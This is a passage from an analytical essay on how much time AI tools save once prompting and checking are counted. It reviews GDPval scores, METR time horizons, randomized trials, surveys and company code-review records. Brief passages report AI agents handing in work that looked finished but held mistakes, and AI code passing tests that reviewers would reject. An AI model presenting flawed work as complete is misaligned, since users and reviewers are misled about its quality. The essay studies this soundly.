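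Newer models do much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human expert in 84.9 per cent of comparisons, against 83.0 for GPT-5.4 and 80.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, did so in 47.6 per cent. These figures include ties, whereas the speed estimates count only wins, so they can't go directly into the table. If users accepted every tie and reviewing still took 109 minutes, using GPT-5.5 would make the work about 2.3 times as fast.

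A model that always succeeded would raise this only to about 3.6, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each output. Beyond that point, better output saves time only if it leads people to review less.

OpenAI's later results are harder to compare with human work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings on a version of GDPval that ranks models against one another, and its *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) says that GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on GDPval by margins that varied with the type of work. The company has also built an internal successor with longer assignments, GDPval v2, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than the previous Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A gain in points doesn't show how long a person would take to review the model's work.

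Scores fall sharply when models have to find the context themselves. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test that puts models in simulated workplaces, including a private equity deal with about 2,000 files to search. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12 per cent of the tasks and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. SemiAnalysis chose unusually hard assignments, so this result doesn't show how well models would do everyday office work. But much of that work also begins with finding the right files, and anyone who finds them for the model has to count that effort in P.

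### The price of reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate.

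In METR's original tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore meant giving it tasks less than a tenth as long. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon at 90 per cent would be about seven minutes.

Which horizon matters depends on how long checking takes. By the break-even formula, giving the model a task of 4 hours 49 minutes with a 50 per cent success rate still saves time if prompting and checking take less than 144 minutes. A programmer with a good test suite can easily stay under that. If checking takes three hours, using the model for the same task wastes time, and the user is better off keeping to shorter tasks or doing the work by hand.

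Later models have much longer horizons. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimates also depend on the method, and a correction in March 2026 lowered those for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR's tasks have goals clear enough for it to score the results, so the horizons may overstate what a model can do with a vague request.

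By October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of its two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23 per cent in March, according to company records reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They completed 35 per cent of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. The rate varied by kind of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users. Users who know these rates can choose where to rely on the agents, which weakens the claim that nobody can foresee the failures. Within each kind of task, however, failures are still hard to foresee, because work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

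### Letting models check, checking samples and accepting errors

A second model can do some of the checking, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the first model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and the second misses a fifth of those errors, two wrong answers remain. If the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge and misses four fifths, eight remain, and the user may trust them more because they passed a check. If the second model also flags a tenth of the 90 correct answers, a person has to spend time reviewing nine answers that were already right.

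Automatic checking works best when it brings in new information, for instance by running the code or opening the cited page. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its finished documents to images and inspect them. This and other instructions removed the stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, cut the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86 per cent to 64 per cent, and raised its win rate by five points.

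Judging quality is harder. The team also trained a model to choose between two pieces of work. It agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. The model is therefore almost as good as a second expert at predicting which piece an expert will prefer, but this doesn't show that it would detect a wrong figure in a long document.

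Checking a sample suits large batches of similar items where a single error does little harm. OpenAI's finance team used its Codex tool to review 24,771 tax forms and, by OpenAI's account, finished two weeks sooner than the year before. If a reviewer checked 300 of the forms at random and found no errors, they could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent, since a rate of 1 per cent would produce a clean sample only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But a rate just below 1 per cent would still mean nearly 250 wrong forms, and the reviewer would probably miss a single form that leads to a large fine. The team would also need a new sample whenever the model or the type of form changed.

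Another approach is to check only the riskier cases. OpenAI's communications staff let an automated agent handle low-risk requests for speakers and send the others to a person. This saves time as long as the system sorts requests by risk correctly, so people still have to check some of those it classed as low-risk.

Some errors aren't worth looking for. If 5 per cent of outputs contain a mistake that takes an hour to fix, the expected loss is 3 minutes per output, so a 15-minute check would take longer than the time it could save. If the mistake takes a thousand minutes to fix, the expected loss is 50 minutes, and a 15-minute check that catches four fifths of the mistakes prevents 40 minutes of that loss. Skipping the check makes sense for a first draft or a list of ideas, where mistakes are minor and reversible, but less sense for a drug dose. People are also tempted to skip it when somebody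 else will bear the consequences of their mistakes.

### Checking as the scarce input

That temptation is central to Catalini, Hui and Wu's economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. As the first cost falls faster than the second, AI can do more and more work that people can't afford to check. The amount of checking people can do, which they call "human verification bandwidth", then limits growth.

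Catalini and colleagues divide work by how much it costs to automate and how much it costs to check. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to check form a safe zone. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since users can judge them in seconds. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check form a "runaway risk zone". In their model, work that is hard to automate stays with people, whether or not anyone can check it.

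They also expect good checkers to become scarcer. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates this work trains fewer people who could later review it. Senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them. They think using AI to verify AI doesn't solve the problem, because shared blind spots create false confidence.

This argument holds even if the models reason well. Catalini and colleagues assume that AI will recombine human knowledge flawlessly, and still conclude that checking becomes the bottleneck. Similarly, the 109-minute review limits the gain on GDPval's tasks however good the model is.

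The argument is weakest in assuming that checking will stay expensive. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend investing in better monitoring tools and in records to check results against, which would make checking cheaper. People also stop checking work once its source has a good track record. A firm doesn't recalculate every figure from an accountant it has employed for ten years, and it could treat a model the same way in tasks where the model's errors were rare and well measured. The claim that verification strictly caps the value of AI is therefore too strong, though it may hold for new kinds of work, where there is no track record.

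Catalini and colleagues also disagree with the critics about what users will do. In the critics' five-step argument, people check carefully and so lose most of the time they saved. But competition pushes firms to skip the check in Catalini and colleagues' economic model, because firms keep the gains while others bear much of the harm from errors. Measured output then rises quickly, but some of it is worthless or harmful. The car-buying experiment fits the model better than the critics' argument, since people saved time largely by not checking.

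## Randomized trials of people working with AI

The break-even formula requires numbers that few workers record, such as how long each check takes and how often they discard an answer. A trial avoids this problem by timing the whole job with and without AI. The measured time includes prompting, checking and redoing, as long as timing continues until the work is finished.

### What random assignment settles

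Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead, because the users may be faster workers anyway and may save AI for the tasks that suit it. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, so the groups being compared have similar proportions of fast workers and easy tasks. Chance can still leave an imbalance, so researchers report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true average effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials.

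The result is only an average. A person can do a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, so the researchers can't observe how long any particular task would have taken the other way.

Completion times also mean little without a measure of quality. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and hands it in after six minutes. A trial that measured only time would make the second analyst look much more productive. Someone therefore has to grade the work, preferably without knowing who used AI.

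Blind grading by people can give very different results from automatic tests. *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, from The Decoder, describes a METR study in which four programmers who maintain open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, sometimes because the code didn't fix the problem. The maintainers also approved only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. After the researchers adjusted for this, the approval rate for AI-written changes was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

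### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known evidence that AI can waste time comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 16 developers recruited for the trial, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

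The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then determined whether they could use AI, which was allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported their own working time.

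The researchers estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Including F matters because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder. They took 34 per cent longer on the raw averages, but 19 per cent longer after this adjustment, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

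Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning researchers were further off, forecasting savings of 39 and 38 per cent. The developers misjudged the effect of AI but weren't bad at judging time in general, since they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longest.

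### How much of the time went on checking?

This trial had no separate "verification step", although some accounts refer to one. The developers wrote and tested their code, submitted it to their projects' usual reviewers, and made any changes the reviewers asked for. The recorded time included the developers' work before and after review, but not the reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues had nobody grade the code blind. Corrections after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that chance could explain.

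Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings about every ten seconds, and kept 84 hours of usable video from 74 tasks, which gives a rough split of the developers' time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4 per cent waiting for it, and some time prompting. They were also idle slightly more.

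By these figures, checking can't account for the whole slowdown. Take a task that lasts 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing AI output takes nine per cent of the 119 minutes, or about 11 minutes, so the task would still take 108 minutes if the review took no time. The true share of checking is probably higher, since the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, and some of that work must have been on AI-written code.

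The developers spent some of their time trying suggestions that they later rejected. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of what Cursor produced, and one developer spent at least an hour on an AI solution before deleting it and starting again by hand. Three quarters of the developers read every line of the code they accepted, and all of them said they had to modify it. Developers also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay because of older data.

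None of this explains why the developers kept using AI when they were free to stop, or why 69 per cent of them went on using Cursor after the trial. Overconfidence is one likely reason. Working with AI may also have felt easier even when it took longer, though the developers disagreed about this.

More practice with Cursor might have helped, but the evidence is thin. Developers with less than 50 hours of experience in it showed no clear improvement as they gained practice. The only developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25 per cent faster with AI. A second developer then told METR that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including him reduced the group's gain to about zero.

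Lijo reanalysed METR's published data and found that the average effect depends on how it is calculated. A method better suited to such a small number of developers gives an interval that just includes zero. The change in total hours, an equally legitimate summary, shows a slowdown of 24 per cent. The same data are consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3 per cent of the tasks or as many as 82 per cent. To detect a 10 per cent effect reliably, METR would have needed about 1,350 tasks. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, pay alone would cost roughly $400,000.

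The trial is good evidence that skilled people can lose time to AI without noticing, but weak evidence about programming in general, because Becker and colleagues chose a setting that strongly favored the developers over the model. The trial also measured only time, which is just one aspect of productivity, as Nate Rush, one of the researchers, says in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*

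### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that can work on a task by themselves. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new ones took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR writes these savings with a minus sign, as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown.

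Both intervals include zero. A bigger problem for METR was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

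Random assignment can balance only the tasks that developers submit. Suppose that ten tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 5 per cent on seven of them and by 80 per cent on the other three. The average saving is 27.5 per cent. If a developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of 5 per cent, however carefully they randomize.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

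The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he withheld from the study tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, on which he thought AI might have helped more.

METR's later estimates come from a survey and an assessment of one company rather than from trials. In the survey, of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. METR (2026) warned that such answers may be far too high, because developers in its first trial had badly misjudged their own speed. In November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that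 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The estimate also measures the pace of progress at one AI company, not the time a developer needs to fix a bug.

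### Writing, software and legal work

Most other trials found gains, and several are older than METR's. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails. Everyone did the first task without ChatGPT, and a randomly chosen half could use it for the second. According to the figures Lijo collects, the group with access took 40 per cent less time, and their work scored 18 per cent higher. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

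The recorded time included any checking participants did before submitting their text. Most did very little, and about two thirds said they had handed in ChatGPT's first answer unedited. This was sensible, since their grades went up, but a mistake in an invented press release harms nobody. The same person might read a real one several times before sending it to journalists.

An early programming trial found an even larger saving. Sida Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, took 56 per cent less time. Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most programming and that the model had probably read a lot of similar code. The developers could also see the automatic tests that their server had to pass. A model could therefore save more than half the time on this task by retrieving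 code, with the tests to confirm that it worked.

Zheyuan Cui and colleagues pooled trials of Copilot in ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies randomly chose which of nearly 5,000 developers in total got access. Those who used Copilot submitted about 26 per cent more pull requests (sets of code changes offered for review), with a wide confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent.

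This measure reflects the time developers spend on checking, which leaves less of the week for other work, but not the time their colleagues spend reviewing the extra code. Developers can also raise the number by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, as Becker and colleagues point out. In company records analysed in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, code output grew far faster than software releases. Cui's trials are therefore strong evidence that Copilot increased activity, but weaker evidence that it increased useful output by the same amount.

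In a trial published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had upper-level law students complete six legal tasks with o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI, and graded the results blind. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview and by 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent.

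Productivity here means quality points per minute, so these figures aren't time savings. A student who scores 20 per cent higher in 20 per cent less time is 50 per cent more productive (1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5). If quality didn't change, a 34 per cent gain would mean about 25 per cent less time. The students using o1-preview also handed in some invented material, which they had either missed when checking or not checked for. Students using Vincent, which searches real legal documents, made about as many such errors as those working without AI. The trial used law students and a model from September 2024, so it can't show how much time a practising lawyer would save with a current model.

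### A rollout that wasn't random

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. The agents got an AI assistant at different times. It suggested replies during a chat, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them. The researchers compared agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it, before and after each group got access.

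The company didn't randomly choose who would get the tool first, so the comparison assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without it. If managers gave it first to teams that were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high. The researchers could check that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but this protects less well against bias than random assignment.

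On average, agents with AI suggestions resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Lijo reports a gain of 30 per cent for the less-skilled agents, whose quality also rose. The most skilled agents gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The hourly figures include the time agents spent reading suggestions. Customers also helped to check the answers, since they usually say so if their software still doesn't work.

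### When help made answers worse

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing an idea for a new product, consultants with GPT-4 took 25 per cent less time and did better work than those without it.

The researchers also designed a similar-looking task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Lijo takes the results below from the 2026 version of the paper.

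| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The share of wrong answers rose from 15.5 per cent without AI to 40 per cent in the group that had been shown how to prompt. These consultants saved 11.5 minutes each, at the price of 24.5 extra wrong answers per hundred tasks. Dividing one by the other gives

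11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

so GPT-4 was worth using here only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. For a recommendation on where to invest, that seems very unlikely.

This result supports the critics' claim that users can't tell where a model will fail. The consultants were skilled and the task was in their own field, yet many still accepted a wrong answer. But the researchers picked the task because the model failed at it, so the trial can't show how often consultants meet such tasks. It's also unclear whether the consultants accepted the errors because they trusted GPT-4 too much, because they thought an exercise without a real client didn't deserve a careful check, or for some other reason. As Lijo notes, researchers could find out by varying the stakes or by telling people the model's error rate.

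A trial with doctors had the opposite result. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave physicians written cases and asked how they would manage the patient. By Lijo's figures, those with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5 points higher. A hospital might well accept the extra time in exchange for the higher scores, although the trial counts against AI if one considers only speed.

### Drafts that someone has to approve

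Medical notes are a good test of the time spent checking AI output, because doctors are responsible for what they sign. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor has to read and correct. In 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a randomized trial of two scribes, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with 238 physicians. Physicians given Nabla spent about 9.5 per cent less time on each note than those without a scribe. DAX Copilot made no clear difference.

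The hospital's record system logged the time doctors spent in the note, including time spent correcting the draft. Doctors used the AI scribes in only about 30 per cent of visits. If Nabla's whole effect came from those visits, it cut the time spent on the note for each one by nearly a third. Doctors reported occasional errors serious enough to matter for a patient's care, and the log can't show how many others they missed.

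Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin introduced an AI scribe to 66 clinicians in stages. The software company had also introduced its assistant in stages, but Afshar's team randomized the order, which makes their study a true randomized trial. Clinicians using the scribe spent about 30 minutes less a day on documentation and reported less exhaustion. Saving half an hour helps a tired doctor, but it is only about 6 per cent of an eight-hour day.

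Reviewing a draft also saved time in an experiment with 13 research coordinators, who copied details from clinical trial plans into a spreadsheet. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) compares starting from an empty sheet with correcting one that a model had filled in. Correcting the model's sheet cut the median time by 40 per cent, from 150 minutes to 90. The average fell by 47 minutes, or 28 per cent, to about 121, so some plans still took a long time to correct. The coordinators had the source document open and could check each entry against it.

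AI drafts may not save time on shorter texts. Liu and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, tested AI drafts of feedback for 88 students on a machine-learning course. The 11 teaching assistants spent about as long editing a draft as they did writing feedback themselves. They gave feedback more often when they had a draft, so their total time went up slightly. A measure of time saved would record this as a loss, even though the students got more feedback.

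### Who gains, and on which tasks

Less experienced people usually gained more. The gap between weak and strong workers narrowed in the customer-support study and among Noy and Zhang's writers. One possible reason, based on the break-even formula, is that an expert who can do a task in ten minutes may spend that long writing the prompt and reading the answer, however good they are at checking.

This pattern also appears within METR's trial, where developers lost more time on familiar kinds of task than on unfamiliar ones. One developer who had never used Git hooks (small programs that run automatically when someone saves a version of the code) thought he would have needed three more hours without AI. The researchers warn that these subgroups are small. Trials also can't randomly assign experience, so another difference between novices and experts may explain part of the pattern.

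The kind of task seems to matter more than how new the model is. Developers in Peng's trial took 56 per cent less time with a tool from 2022, while those in METR's took 19 per cent longer with much better models from 2025. Peng's developers were writing a small program from scratch and could run tests to check it, whereas METR's were changing enormous programs whose standards were partly unwritten. The trials also differed in their participants and tools, so they can't isolate the effect of easy checking, but a weak model evidently can save a lot of time on a suitable task.

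Better models still help when the task stays the same. METR's two trials come closest to a direct comparison. AI slowed the returning developers down in the first trial but probably sped them up about a year later. The selection problems probably make that improvement look smaller than it was. In law, earlier trials found that GPT-4 made work faster but improved its quality little, whereas Schwarcz and colleagues found improvements in both speed and quality.

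### Few trials use 2026 models

Almost no published trials test people working with a model released in 2026. In May, METR noted that the most relevant experiments, apart from its own two, dated from 2024 or earlier. Researchers need months to recruit people, run a trial and publish it, and by then several newer models are available. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR thinks comparing AI researchers' work with and without AI would be extremely informative, but that such an experiment is hard to organise.

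Some 2026 company experiments suggest large productivity gains. *Design-System-Aware Development with AI* (2026) reports gains of 47 to 69 per cent when developers built apps with an AI that followed the company's own design rules. Such written rules supply some of the context that METR's developers had to keep in their heads. The result is weak evidence about work whose rules nobody has written down.

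METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks. Assigning the tasks would stop developers from withholding the work AI helps with most, but it would also bring back the artificial exercises METR had tried to avoid.

Lijo tested checking itself with 2026 models, but the checker was a model rather than a person. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs and could look up each of nine figures, with each lookup taking a stated amount of time. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30 per cent, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt understated the rate as 3 per cent, the model looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with an error. It corrected every error it looked up, so the remaining errors were all in figures it hadn't checked. This isn't evidence about people, though it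 resembles what the consultants did.

Lijo had planted those errors. When Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrote 140 briefs without planted errors, it made no mistakes. Its error rate on such briefs is therefore below about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At the costs stated in the prompt, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5 per cent, so a user who had seen this record could have stopped reviewing such briefs.

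## Surveys and company records of time saved and time spent checking

Most trials timed a few dozen or a few hundred people on a narrow set of tasks, and hardly any used models from 2026. Surveys and company records cover many more people and newer tools. However, surveys depend on workers' own estimates of their time, and company records show what people produced but rarely how long anyone spent checking it.

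### Eleven hours saved, six spent

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. AI users said it saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week on what the researchers call botsitting, the work of making AI usable. That included 2.3 hours supplying context, 2.2 supervising the output and 1.7 debugging it. The Work AI Institute published the survey in June 2026. Several of the researchers work at universities, but the institute belongs to Glean, which sells AI tools for finding and using a firm's internal information.

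The average user gains 4.6 hours a week if the 6.4 hours of extra work still have to be subtracted from the 11 hours people reported saving, or the full 11 if people had already subtracted them. Glean evidently thinks they still have to be subtracted. Its *The hidden work of making AI usable* states that more than half of the saved time "comes back in another form", and 6.4 is 58 per cent of 11. Its *AI has arrived at work. The organizational impact hasn't* is vaguer and mentions only "some of that time".

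Two of the researchers have suggested that users don't fully count the extra work. Paul Leonardi said most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools to get the savings they claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work*. Rebecca Hinds told the Financial Times that workers don't count all the time they spend waiting for AI agents, according to *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken* by the writer Cal Newport. Her wording implies that they count some of it, so the true saving could lie between 4.6 and 11 hours.

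The net saving could also be lower, because botsitting made up only 37 per cent of the about 17.3 hours a week people spent on AI. The other hours went to producing work with AI (6.2) and to learning the tools and building agents (4.7). The net saving depends on which of these hours people had already subtracted.

| Hours already subtracted | Hours left to subtract | Net saving per week |
|---|---|---|
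| All time spent on AI | 0 | 11 |
| Producing work and learning | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Producing work only | 11.1 | about 0 |
| None | 17.3 | −6.3 |

The last row would apply if the 11 hours measure only how much work people no longer do by hand. The researchers may have calculated the saving that way, because respondents said AI automates 27 per cent of their output, and 27 per cent of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. But a real loss of six hours a week seems unlikely when three quarters of users say AI makes them more productive. A saving of 4.6 hours fits Glean's account best, but it is a rough guess.

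Checking is only part of the extra work. Supervising and debugging took 3.9 hours a week, and supplying context belongs with prompting in the break-even formula. People who said AI had improved both the speed and the quality of their work spent 40 per cent of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33 per cent for those who reported little benefit, so some of this work may be how they get good results.

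### Who answers, and what they are asked

Surveys by companies that sell AI, or advice about it, can produce very different figures depending on who answers. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of 8,989 people saved at least eight hours a week. But the survey counted only regular AI users, so people who had tried AI and given up couldn't lower the figure. The share was 60 per cent among leaders and 42 per cent among frontline office staff, so a sample with more executives would show a larger saving even if nobody saved more time. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards senior people and technology firms, though they say the main findings hold after adjustment.

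Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. Hinds and colleagues report that 69 per cent of AI users admit to handing in AI-generated work that they haven't checked, don't understand or couldn't defend. But this figure also includes people who used an unapproved tool, even if they checked every word. When asked more specific questions, about 39 per cent said they sometimes hand in work they haven't fully checked, and 12 per cent said they knowingly hand in output they believe is wrong.

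Glean also has an interest in the survey's conclusion that AI tools lack context about the companies using them, because its product is meant to supply that context. The conclusion may still be right, since the developers in METR's study also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down for a model to read.

### Work passed to colleagues

When one worker saves time by using AI, a colleague can lose time dealing with the result. In September 2025, Harvard Business Review published a survey of 1,150 American office workers by researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp. The researchers asked about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help with the task. About 40 per cent of the workers had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186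 a month for each worker affected.

Suppose an AI draft saves its author 40 minutes but is so padded that three colleagues each need an extra 15 minutes to understand it. The firm loses five minutes overall, although a survey of authors would record a saving of 40.

The two-hour estimate is doubtful, however. The recipients were judging other people's work after reading a description of bad AI output, and they couldn't always know whether AI had written it. Hinds and colleagues asked about cleaning up AI-assisted work and got an average of only 19 to 23 minutes per incident. The two surveys didn't ask exactly the same question, but a fivefold difference suggests neither figure is precise. Careless colleagues also wasted people's time before AI, and neither figure measures how much worse the problem has become.

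### Why people misjudge the saving

To estimate how much time AI saved them, people have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. They can be wrong even about whether it saved time. Developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

People may also report saving time on work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose someone uses AI to make a chart in 10 minutes that would have taken two hours by hand, but they wouldn't have made it without AI. They may report saving 110 minutes, although they spent an extra 10 minutes on a chart that may still be worth having. Such cases may be common, since 63 per cent of the workers in Hinds's survey said that AI let them do things they couldn't do before.

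Some people also have reasons to answer inaccurately. A third of workers told Hinds and colleagues that they exaggerate their AI skills, and a third said they play down how much AI helps them. These tendencies bias the estimates in opposite directions but don't necessarily cancel out.

Employees know still less about the effect on their employer, because few can separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened that year. Only 13 per cent said AI had made their organisation perform significantly better, but anyone who had noticed a modest improvement would have had to answer no.

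### A company that doubled its code changes

Company records, unlike surveys, don't depend on workers' memories. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

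The researchers estimated AI's effect by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then adjusting for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14 while those colleagues go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 1.4/1.2, or about 17 per cent more pull requests.

By this method, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. After a strict adjustment for month-to-month changes across the company, output reached about 1.5 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the estimate may partly reflect other changes in their work. He and colleagues think there is strong evidence that AI raised output, but that the size of the effect is uncertain.

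The added pull requests were larger, and more of them were new features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers weren't simply splitting one change into two to meet the public target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The company put no limit on its developers' AI use, so He and colleagues treat the gain as closer to an upper bound than to the industry average.

Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before, and the changes were larger. Someone who spent an hour a day on reviews would go from four to eight, leaving seven and a half minutes for each instead of 15. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rates at which developers later reversed or fixed merged changes stayed flat.

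Review therefore became scarce at this company, but the number of changes still doubled. The code may never have needed so much human attention, in which case people can check less without losing much, and critics overestimate the time checking requires. Or the harm may take longer to appear, since code that is hard to maintain can waste people's time for years without anyone reversing it. Even if the share of changes that are reversed stays the same, the number of reversals doubles when the number of changes does.

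Some open-source projects relaxed their reviews without any such target. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written with AI closed without an explicit review. When contributors with little ownership of the code used AI, reviewers approved their work faster and with less scrutiny than core members' work. For work done without AI, core members got the faster and lighter reviews. This fits Catalini, Hui and Wu's prediction that people would skip checks they couldn't keep up with.

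### More code than finished software

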